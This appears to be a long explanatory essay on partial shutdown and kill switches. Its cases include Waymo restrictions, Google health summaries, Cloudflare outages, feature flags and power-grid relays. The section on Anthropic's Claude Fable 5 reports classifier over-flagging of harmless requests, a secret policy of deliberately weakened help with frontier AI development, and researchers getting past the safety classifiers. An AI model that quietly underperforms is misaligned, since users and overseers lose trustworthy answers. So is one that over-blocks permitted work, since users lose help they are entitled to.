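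On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. According to the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, the day of the San Antonio flood. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations detected and responded to freeway closures.

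Waymo then eased the restriction, but on 18 May seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. They drove between the cones marking the next lane as closed. Waymo concluded that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the root causes.

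"Construction zone" would have been the narrowest condition in both cases, but a car that fails to recognise construction zones cannot detect when that condition applies. Whatever detects the condition has to be independent of the fault. Waymo could have used a list of planned closures, which does not depend on what the car sees, but the list's accuracy would depend on the information that road authorities provide. Freeways are on every map, so restricting freeway driving as a whole made misses unlikely, but it also restricted many trips that would never have met a construction zone.

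The two restrictions also had different conditions for ending. The first ended when Waymo had better ways of dealing with closures. That suited the Phoenix cases, where cars had missed signs for planned work, but the Bay Area cars entered differently, through a line of cones. Waymo had probably addressed the version of the fault it had seen but not the underlying weakness. The committee set a stricter test for lifting the second restriction by tying it to root causes.

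On 8 June Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles (the separate flood recall covered 3,791). Waymo first reported the recall to the regulator on 17 June, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and gave no date for a return to freeways. The amended version of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo installed this software between 16 and 29 June.

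Waymo's filing and press coverage differ on when freeway driving resumed. According to the amended filing, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. But on 30 July, KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported the return as news, quoting a Waymo spokesperson: "We are welcoming riders on freeways again". These accounts can both be true if the cars first drove on freeways without public passengers. Waymo has not confirmed this, but it fits the difference between "operations" and "riders", and the plan to bring passengers back gradually, starting in Phoenix. If so, Waymo tested the repair on freeways for about five weeks before carrying public passengers there.

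KPRC also mentions 13 incidents in closed construction zones, without injuries or collisions, which matches the total of six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. So nearly half happened before the first restriction, and the rest after Waymo had eased it.

### School buses in Austin

Place and time are the easiest conditions to recognise, but they only help if they match the fault. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software wrongly classified some cars as blocking the school bus, and they moved.

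The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it decided to recall the 3,067 vehicles that had run the faulty software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo declined because it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers did. But the district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said its updates resolved the problem. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but if any involved updated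 cars, Waymo's case for refusing was weak.

The district's condition would have been simple to set up, since school locations are fixed and their hours are public. But it was a poor match for the fault. School buses also pick up children along their routes, often far from any school, and Waymo's cars would still have met them there. The condition would also have blocked many trips past schools that involved no stopped bus. Restricting all streets along bus routes during bus hours would have prevented more of the encounters with stopped buses, but it would also have blocked more trips.

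Waymo could also have rolled back to the previous release. The fault only appeared with the August release, so a rollback would have removed it at every bus stop without any need to recognise a bus, a school or the time of day. It would also have removed any other improvements in that release. Either measure would have been most useful in October, when the company knew the cause but had not yet updated its cars.

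### Health questions in Google Search

Topics are harder to recognise than places, because people can ask the same question in many ways. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, gave misleading health advice. One search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned numbers that did not account for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so a seriously ill person could have mistaken an abnormal result for a healthy one.

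On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Shorter versions of the question, such as "lft reference range", still produced a summary. Several hours later, a TechCrunch journalist tried these searches and got no summaries. Google may have widened the removal, or the results may have differed between users. Google did not comment on individual removals, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

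If Google did match exact wordings, it chose about the narrowest condition possible, which causes almost no false matches but misses every rewording nobody anticipated. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, welcomed the removal but worried that Google was dealing with individual searches and not with the larger problem of AI summaries on health.

Switching off the summaries for a wider condition, such as all questions about the normal range of a medical test, would have caused users little inconvenience, because they would still have had the ordinary page of search results that people had used for health questions for decades. However, many of the summaries removed may have been helpful. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate.

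The TechCrunch journalist also found that, after the removal, Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search. An operator who switches off a topic has to switch it off everywhere the same or a similar model answers questions.

### Cybersecurity and biology requests in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built a much more elaborate topic-based switch into Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it and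 the user sees a notice.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also warned that they would catch some harmless requests and that, for the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus. This average therefore combined many people who never asked about these topics with some who asked mostly about them.

Outside testers measured much higher rates on some kinds of work. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*:

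| What the testers or Anthropic counted | Share that the classifiers flagged |
|---|---|
| All sessions at launch (Anthropic) | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Long tasks for agents in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI also showed that an average can hide the loss. It scored Fable 5 once with Opus answering the flagged questions and once with every flagged question counted as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving the model from second place to 94th. An operator who wants to know how much users lose under a condition should therefore measure the loss separately for those whose work falls under it.

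#### Complaints about false matches

Complaints began at once. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) includes one from Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got an answer from Opus the day after the launch, though Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared. Some users also reported that sessions stopped in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

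Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false matches when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless, so blocking them would mostly stop people who had done nothing wrong.

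False matches can also affect more than the request that caused them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user did not write can trigger a switch. The rest of the conversation then stays with Opus until the user changes back. Even then, Fable 5 may hand over to Opus again if the original request is still in the conversation. A condition for switching needs a rule for when the switch ends as well as when it begins, and in this case the user has to help end it.

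Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request gets no answer from either model. An agent in the middle of a long task could then end up with no result instead of a slightly worse one.

#### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic treated one topic differently at launch. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help with developing frontier language models, without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

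The reaction was much stronger than one might expect from the figure. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the secrecy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, one day after the launch. Like flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology, those on this topic would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

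*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which was about how narrow the condition could be. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives, and this let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company now calls this "the wrong tradeoff" and has apologised.

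Someone who sees a notice can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears, so hiding it makes evasion harder, as does widening the condition. But hiding the fallback also makes each false match worse, because the user cannot tell a weakened answer from the model's best effort. They may rely on it, and they have no reason to try another model. They also cannot report the mistake, so the operator loses one of the main ways to find out how often it happens. The X-ray report that leaves a line blank instead of printing "not checked" has the same fault.

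Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it, partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing models and partly for national security. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave the example of an adversary using Claude to optimise its own chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

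#### A missed condition in June

The order that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June followed the opposite error, a miss by the classifiers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past them to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the miss was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The argument rests on what Anthropic calls a *safety margin*. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only the harmless requests within the margin. A wide condition thus reduces the number of misses and the harm from a typical miss. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Anthropic model.

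The classifier that Anthropic trained before the model's return blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This was the same tradeoff as in the hospital's first widening, except that Anthropic didn't say how much the false flags increased.

#### The narrowing of August 2026

In early August Anthropic narrowed the biology condition. The change reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now stay with Fable 5.

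Anthropic did this mainly through better recognition. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted topics, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which seek knowledge that can serve both good and harmful purposes. The 85% refers only to fallbacks. Without a matching figure for how many dangerous requests the narrower condition misses, readers can't tell whether recognition improved or the boundary merely moved.

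Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Harmless and dangerous work in these fields can look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine, for instance, must grow the pathogen it protects against. Rewording the rules cannot fully separate two requests that have the same text but different purposes.

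In such cases, Anthropic sets a condition on who the user is instead of on the topic. Organisations can apply for less restricted access to Mythos, and the company checks who they are. This works like the allowlists in *Deployment corrections* and has the same weakness, which is that someone else could gain control of an approved account.

The condition narrowed again in November. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks down about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity to give 55% overall. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go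 to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

#### Whether Anthropic was right to start wide

Anthropic started with a wide biology classifier because the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back until the classifier was precise. That would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never asked about biology. The company also judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a false match only led to an answer from a weaker model.

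The critics' strongest point is that the restrictions hindered the people with the best reasons to use the model. Security researchers who defend networks ask many of the same questions as attackers, and biologists who develop medicines may ask about toxins. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the restrictions would slow research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Others objected to the distribution of power. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

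For biology and cybersecurity, starting with a wide condition seems defensible because the fallback was good. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable 5 came out, so most people whose requests were wrongly flagged were no worse off than just before the release. By contrast, a Waymo customer in a paused city gets no ride. The argument is weaker for developers who had not set up the fallback. It also weakens over time unless Anthropic moves flagged requests to a newer model, as it has done for biology but not for cybersecurity.

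Howard's objection is harder to answer by adjusting the classifiers. A restriction on frontier AI development could have no false matches and still favour the company that sets it. Anthropic's commercial interest in that restriction gives others a reason to check what it covers, which they can do only now that users can see when it applies.

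## Keeping the combinations of switches testable

Every function or condition that an operator can control separately adds a switch. Every on/off switch doubles the number of settings the system can be in, so n independent switches give 2^n settings. The last column of the table assumes a one-minute automatic test.

| Switches | Settings | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (one per group of findings in the X-ray tool) | 16 | 16 minutes |
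| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 40 (one per finding) | About 1.1 trillion | 2 million years |

The operator will never use most of these settings, but it can't know in advance which ones an incident will require. The number of possible fallback models grows in the same way, but the operator at least chooses which of those to train. Staff may first use an untested setting in an emergency, when the system is already faulty and they have little time to think.

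Testing each switch by itself is enough if the functions don't affect each other, but it can miss interactions that nobody knows about.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare's servers receive a new file listing the model's input variables.

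On 18 November 2025 this file brought down much of Cloudflare's network. Prince (2025), the company's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate variables. The model normally used about 60 variables, and the software had room for 200. The new file contained more than 200, so the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy (the software that routes traffic) crashed when it read the file. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real visitors.

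The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the new files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic with an earlier version. Cloudflare's planned repairs included adding more global kill switches, which turn off a feature across the whole network.

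Seventeen days later, a kill switch caused the next outage. It belonged to an existing system, not to the new ones Cloudflare had just promised. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites. The firewall had to read more of each request, so they began enlarging its memory buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger buffer, and nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off.

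The firewall works through a list of rules, each with an action such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes it run a second list of rules, and the test rules were on such a list. The fault arose in three steps:

1. Normally, when the firewall reaches an "execute" rule, it runs the second list and creates a record for the results.
2. The kill switch made the firewall skip the rule, so it did not create the record.
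3. When the firewall later collected the results, it saw that the rule's action was still "execute" and tried to use the missing record. This caused an error, and the visitor got an error page instead of the website.

The code should have checked whether the record existed. The mistake had done no harm for years because nobody had ever applied a kill switch to an "execute" rule. Staff had followed the standard procedure, and the kill switch had worked several times on other rules.

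A switch meant to remove one internal tool caused an outage for customers who were on the older proxy and also used Cloudflare's Managed Ruleset, a ready-made set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12.

The engineers had also used an emergency control for something that was not an emergency. They released the larger buffer gradually because it affected customers, but the kill switch, which was not supposed to affect any, reached every server within seconds.

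In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), a software engineer who strongly favours kill switches points out that every reliability feature makes a system more complex, and that the added complexity can create failures nobody foresaw.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare announced a repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), two weeks after the second outage. The company had long released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and automatically reversed a release if errors rose. Changes to settings, however, reached the whole network within seconds, without these safeguards. In both outages, security controls also kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. In November, customers had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page depended on a product that was down.

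Cloudflare completed the plan in 2026. Most changes to settings now go out in stages, with automatic rollback. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last one that worked. If it has no such file, the product lets traffic through without the check or blocks it, whichever Cloudflare has judged less harmful for that product. For the bot model, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through. Staff also have backup access to 18 key internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

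Releasing a kill switch in stages makes it slower, which partly defeats its purpose, but the delay can be short. On 5 December automatic alerts arrived three minutes after the change. If the switch had spent its first five minutes on a representative 1% of traffic, about 0.3% of all traffic would have failed instead of 28%. The sample has to include the customers at risk, because a first stage without anyone on the older proxy would have shown no failures. And when an agent is sending out fraudulent payments, five minutes may be too long to wait.

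### Testing every pair

Testers can't try every setting of ten switches, but they can try every pair of positions. Any two functions have four: both running, both off, or only one of them off. *Pairwise testing* chooses the settings so that all four occur at least once for every two functions. Ten functions form 45 pairs, and each test covers one combination for all 45 at once, so a few tests go a long way. For ten functions, A to J, six tests are enough:

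| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | off | off | off | off | off | off | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | off | off | off | – | – | – | off | off | off | – |
| 4 | off | – | – | off | off | – | off | off | – | off |
| 5 | – | off | – | off | – | off | off | – | off | off |
| 6 | – | – | off | – | off | off | – | off | off | off |

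Each function is off in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two functions are off in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so any two functions are both off in at least one test. Because their sets differ, each is also off in a test where the other runs. Both run in test 1.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives this construction and a general formula. The largest number of switches that pairwise testing can cover with N tests is the number of ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1. Six tests can cover ten switches, because there are ten ways to choose three items from five. Seven tests can cover up to 15 and eight up to 35, so 20 switches need eight tests. The X-ray tool's 40 switches would need nine.

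Tests 2 to 6 each switch off six functions, but staff in an incident would usually hope to switch off just one. An operator should therefore also test switching off each function by itself and all of them together, which makes 17 tests for ten switches.

A crash shows up in a single run, but a higher error rate takes many cases to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes 832 cases, according to the calculation for the hospital's monitoring. Testing six settings would take about 5,000 cases, which the hospital could supply from stored X-rays with known answers. Testing all 1,024 settings would take about 850,000.

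### How many factors real failures involve

Pairwise testing is only useful if most failures depend on one or two factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence on this from several kinds of software:

- **Medical devices.** Of 342 recalls over 15 years, 109 had reports detailed enough to analyse. Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault required four factors.
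- **A web browser and a web server.** One or two factors were enough to cause more than 70% of the documented failures. None needed more than six.
- **Planning software on a NASA spacecraft.** Testing all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of bug in the planner, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a two-factor fault in a medical device, which failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Pairwise tests could easily miss a four-factor fault that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe in an infusion pump. It occurred only on day 31, after the pump had given a dose on demand, with the pump time unchanged and the battery in a particular state.

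The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn did much of this work, therefore considers pairs insufficient. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors when a system needs strong assurance. Lawrence and colleagues list the smallest number of tests this takes, or the range in which it lies if nobody had found the exact number by 2011. For ten switches:

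| What the tests cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every triple | 12 |
| Every set of four | 24 |
| Every set of five | 48 to 56 |
| Every set of six | 96 to 116 |
| Every setting | 1,024 |

Going from pairs to triples requires only six more tests, so there is little reason to stop at pairs if the tests are automatic. If the fallback is a person, each test takes up staff time, and even six more may be a lot.

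These sets don't test the order in which staff use the switches, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Their evidence comes from conventional software, so it probably applies to the switches and the code around an AI model, but there is less reason to expect a neural network's mistakes to depend on so few factors.

#### Would pairwise testing have found the December fault?

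The Cloudflare fault occurred only when three factors were present together: a kill switch on an "execute" rule, the older proxy and the Managed Ruleset. Pairwise testing, which covers every pair of factor values, can be done with four tests for three yes/no factors, and there are exactly two ways to choose those four. Only one of the two sets includes the combination with all three factors present, so testers who picked a set at random would have had an even chance of finding the fault. Testing all eight combinations would have found it.

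But this assumes that somebody had listed the kind of rule as a factor. A tester who thought of the kill switch as simply on or off might have tried it only on a "block" rule and concluded that it worked. The best protection would have been a simpler test that applied the kill switch to every kind of rule on both versions of the proxy. Cloudflare's account mentions four rule actions, so this would have taken eight tests with the usual rulesets in place. Before testing combinations of switches, an operator should test each switch on every kind of thing it can switch off.

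### What happens to switches over time

Software companies have long managed large numbers of switches. A *feature flag* (or feature toggle) is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. Flags have uses such as kill switches, gradual releases and experiments.

*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) tracked the flags in Kubernetes and GitLab, two large open-source products. Kubernetes manages software across many servers, and programmers use GitLab to build and release software. *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022) studied Office, and *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) studied the delivery company DoorDash.

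| Software | Flags | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 155 | 603 added and 448 removed in eight and a half years |
| GitLab | 403 | 3,442 added and 3,038 removed in five years |
| Microsoft Office | About 12,000 | Teams add and remove flags every day |
| DoorDash | Over 56,000 | About 2,300 new flags a month |

Flags are easy to add and forget. In Kubernetes and GitLab, developers are supposed to remove a flag once the new function is stable, but half of all flags last at least 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 days in GitLab. Tërnava found 33 active flags that were older than any flag the same project had removed, and called them permanent in practice. GitLab removes 88% of its flags and Kubernetes removes 74%, but GitLab's total grows faster because it adds many more.

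Schröder and colleagues found hundreds of interdependent flags in Office, and had often seen untested interactions cause undesirable behaviour, although some engineers argue that combinations hardly matter because most flags don't interact. Schröder and colleagues put the number of combinations at about 72 million, but this counts only pairs of flags. The number of possible settings for 12,000 on/off flags has more than 3,600 digits.

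Office often checks one flag only if another has a certain value, so a test can set both flags and never reach the code that depends on the second. The 18 tests that the pairwise formula gives for 12,000 flags could therefore cover every pair of positions and still miss some of that code. Schröder and colleagues searched usage logs for such links between flags, and over 90% of the links they reported were real. Once the links are known, testers can try every combination within each small set of linked flags and largely ignore other combinations.

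Old flags can also be dangerous on their own. Knight Capital, for example, reused one that still started abandoned code. DoorDash had 1,659 stale flags in May 2026. Its engineers estimate that removing one by hand takes one to two hours, so removing them all would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours. Chandratre and Datar built a system of AI agents to remove flags and tested it on 50. The agents produced usable changes for 45, averaging $4.79 and 13.8 minutes per flag. At that price, attempting all 1,659 would cost about $8,000. An engineer first confirms which setting to make permanent, because the default in the code may differ from the one in use.

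DoorDash counts a flag as stale if, among other things, nobody has changed it for 90 days. A good kill switch may go unchanged for years, so any operator that automates its flag cleanup needs a list of exceptions, as DoorDash has, or it may delete the switches it is keeping for emergencies. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) similarly distinguishes flags for releases and experiments, which should be short-lived, from flags that let operators disable a misbehaving function, which are long-lived by design.

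### Named modes instead of free combinations

An operator can also reduce the number of settings that staff are allowed to use. Meta does this with a system called Defcon, which switches off less important functions when Facebook, Instagram or Messenger is close to running out of computing capacity. Meza, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *Defcon*, report that some products have hundreds of switches. In an emergency, staff normally choose among four levels:

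| Level | Intended for | Target reduction in computing demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Normal operation | None |
| 3 | Small surges, such as New Year's Eve | 5% |
| 2 | Loss of a data center region | 10% |
| 1 | Rare emergencies, such as a global outage | 20% |

Each level switches off everything that the milder levels do. A product with 300 switches therefore has four settings to test instead of 2^300, and three products together have 64. On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook rose unexpectedly at the busiest time of day. Staff chose level 3 at about 6:35, moved to level 2 at 7:15 and restored everything at around 8:00, and there was no outage.

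This works well for overload because switching off any large function helps, so Meta can start with the ones users will miss least. But when an AI component is faulty, the fault may be in a function that the mild levels leave running, so modes for AI faults should follow the likely causes instead. The hospital could define seven modes for its X-ray tool: normal, last month's version, each of the four groups switched off on its own, and the whole tool off. Staff could not switch off two groups while keeping the others, but they could test every mode in a day or two.

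Where staff need to set switches independently, the control software can block harmful combinations. In the hospital's guideline assistant, staff should not be able to switch off the answer filter while the language model keeps answering, or pair a new embedding model with an old index. Such rules also reduce testing. If ten switches form five pairs, and in each pair the second function may run only when the first does, each pair has three permitted settings instead of four, so there are 3^5 = 243 combinations instead of 1,024. The rules need testing too, and none of them should prevent staff from switching everything off.

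### Owners, dates and drills

Each switch needs an owner, because somebody has to notice when it stops working. The definition of every Defcon switch names the team on call for it. Kubernetes developers write an owner next to a flag and sometimes a planned removal date, such as three releases after the feature becomes stable. Tërnava also mentions a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a team must remove an old flag before it adds a new one.

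An automatic removal date would be dangerous for a kill switch. It is better to record when somebody last tested the switch and when the next test is due. The owner can then decide at each test whether the function still needs a switch.

Meta frequently runs tests that switch off functions for between 0.01% and 2% of users and compares them with users who keep every function. Four times a year, Meta tests a service on all its users. It also tests several products at once, which has revealed interactions between them. For example, reducing another system that sends requests to Facebook's servers lowered their load, even with all of Facebook's own functions running. Savings also differed between a simple test and one that simulated the loss of data centers, partly because the servers that took over traffic did not yet have the data they needed in fast memory.

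Meta's staff also rehearse hypothetical emergencies. The tool that operates the switches depends on as few other systems as possible, so it should still work when much else has failed. Cloudflare's drill served the same purpose, because staff must be able to log in to use a switch.

### Are coarse switches any better tested?

A defender of fine units could reply that coarse switches go unused for even longer. A hospital may switch off one of an X-ray tool's findings every few months but never switch off the whole tool. Testing the coarse switch also disturbs more people. In an example from Meta at the most severe level, switching off one function reduced the time users spent in the app by 0.36%, while switching off functions across the whole product reduced it by 11%.

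The reply is right about a single test, but fine switches need more tests. If a product had 100 switches with that effect, testing each in turn would lose a total of 36% of one test period's app time, spread over 100 periods. That is more than three times the loss from one test of the whole product. Meta also limits the loss from its severe tests by running the small ones on only 0.01% of users. It still needs to test on all users occasionally, because a small test cannot show whether a fallback can handle the full load.

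Rarely used fallbacks are a problem however much of a system a switch turns off. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that fallbacks can cause more trouble than they prevent, sometimes years after they were built, and reports that Amazon almost never uses them in such systems. Most AI operators can't avoid fallbacks altogether, but they can use them regularly. If radiologists always read a random 1% of X-rays without the AI tool, they will already have practice when an emergency forces them to work without it. Only an occasional full shift without the tool would show whether they could read all the X-rays themselves.

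Coarse switches therefore have an advantage only if the operator tests them. Suppose the hospital can manage 20 tests a year. It could test the switch for the whole tool and the four group switches every three months, or it could test 20 of the 40 single-finding switches once each. The first plan gives staff five switches they can use with some confidence in an emergency. The second leaves the other 20 single-finding switches and all five coarse switches untested that year.

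## What power grids, water networks and aircraft show about partial shutdown

Power companies, water utilities and airlines were shutting down parts of running systems long before anyone deployed AI. They have dealt with switches that fail, neighbours who lose service when a faulty part is shut off, and staff who must work with whatever is left. Their rules also include numbers, which AI operators mostly lack.

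### Power grids: the nearest breaker opens first

A short circuit lets a very large current flow from the power source to the fault. A *relay* measures the current and, if it is too high, signals a *circuit breaker* to cut it. Software circuit breakers are named after this device. According to GE Vernova's *Distribution System Feeder Overcurrent Protection*, a relay is selective if the fewest possible devices operate and the fewest customers lose power.

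This is hard because the current passes through every relay between the source and the fault, so all of them detect the fault. With *time grading*, each relay waits a different time before opening its breaker. Suppose a power line has three sections, each with a relay and a breaker at its start. The relay nearest the source waits 0.7 seconds, the next waits 0.4 and the farthest waits 0.1.

| Fault in | Relay trips after | Sections without power | If that breaker fails |
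|---|---|---|---|
| Far section | 0.1 seconds | Far | Middle breaker opens at 0.4 seconds |
| Middle section | 0.4 seconds | Middle and far | Near breaker opens at 0.7 seconds |
| Near section | 0.7 seconds | All three | A breaker closer to the source has to open |

When a fault occurs in the far section, all three relays start timing. The far relay trips first, the current stops, and the other two reset. If the far breaker sticks, the current keeps flowing and the middle relay trips 0.3 seconds later. One more section loses power, but nobody has to notice the stuck breaker or decide how to respond.

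The time gap between two relays has to be long enough for the first breaker to clear the fault before the second one trips. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults* gives typical gaps of 0.4 seconds for electromechanical relays and 0.3 seconds for digital ones. In its example of an older relay that should trip after 0.5 seconds, the required gap is 0.375 seconds. This consists of 0.125 seconds for timing and measurement errors, 0.1 for the breaker to open, 0.05 for the relay's momentum and 0.1 as a safety margin. If the gap is too short, both breakers open, so more customers lose power than necessary and the fault is harder to locate.

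Each section added to a power line lengthens the delay before the relay nearest the source can act. With ten relays in a row, that relay would have to wait 2.8 seconds, although faults near the source produce the largest currents, which do damage for as long as they flow. Dividing the line more finely therefore slows the response to the worst faults.

Engineers can reduce this problem with relays that trip sooner when the current is higher. One standard version waits

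t = T × 0.14 / (M^0.02 − 1) seconds

where M is the current as a multiple of the relay's setting and T is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With T = 0.1, the relay waits 0.43 seconds at five times its setting and 0.23 seconds at 20 times. But the size of the current is a poor guide to a fault's exact position. Schneider Electric calculates that two faults a few metres apart, on either side of a breaker, may differ in current by only about 0.1%.

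#### Zones that overlap

A *differential* relay does not need to wait. It compares the current that enters a section with the current that leaves it, and a difference means that the fault is inside. The drawback is that it ignores faults anywhere else. If there were a gap between two protected zones, neither relay would react to a fault in the gap. Engineers therefore let neighbouring zones overlap, usually around a breaker. A fault in the overlap switches off both zones, which is more than necessary but much better than leaving the fault in place. (Line-replaceable units, by contrast, work better without overlap.)

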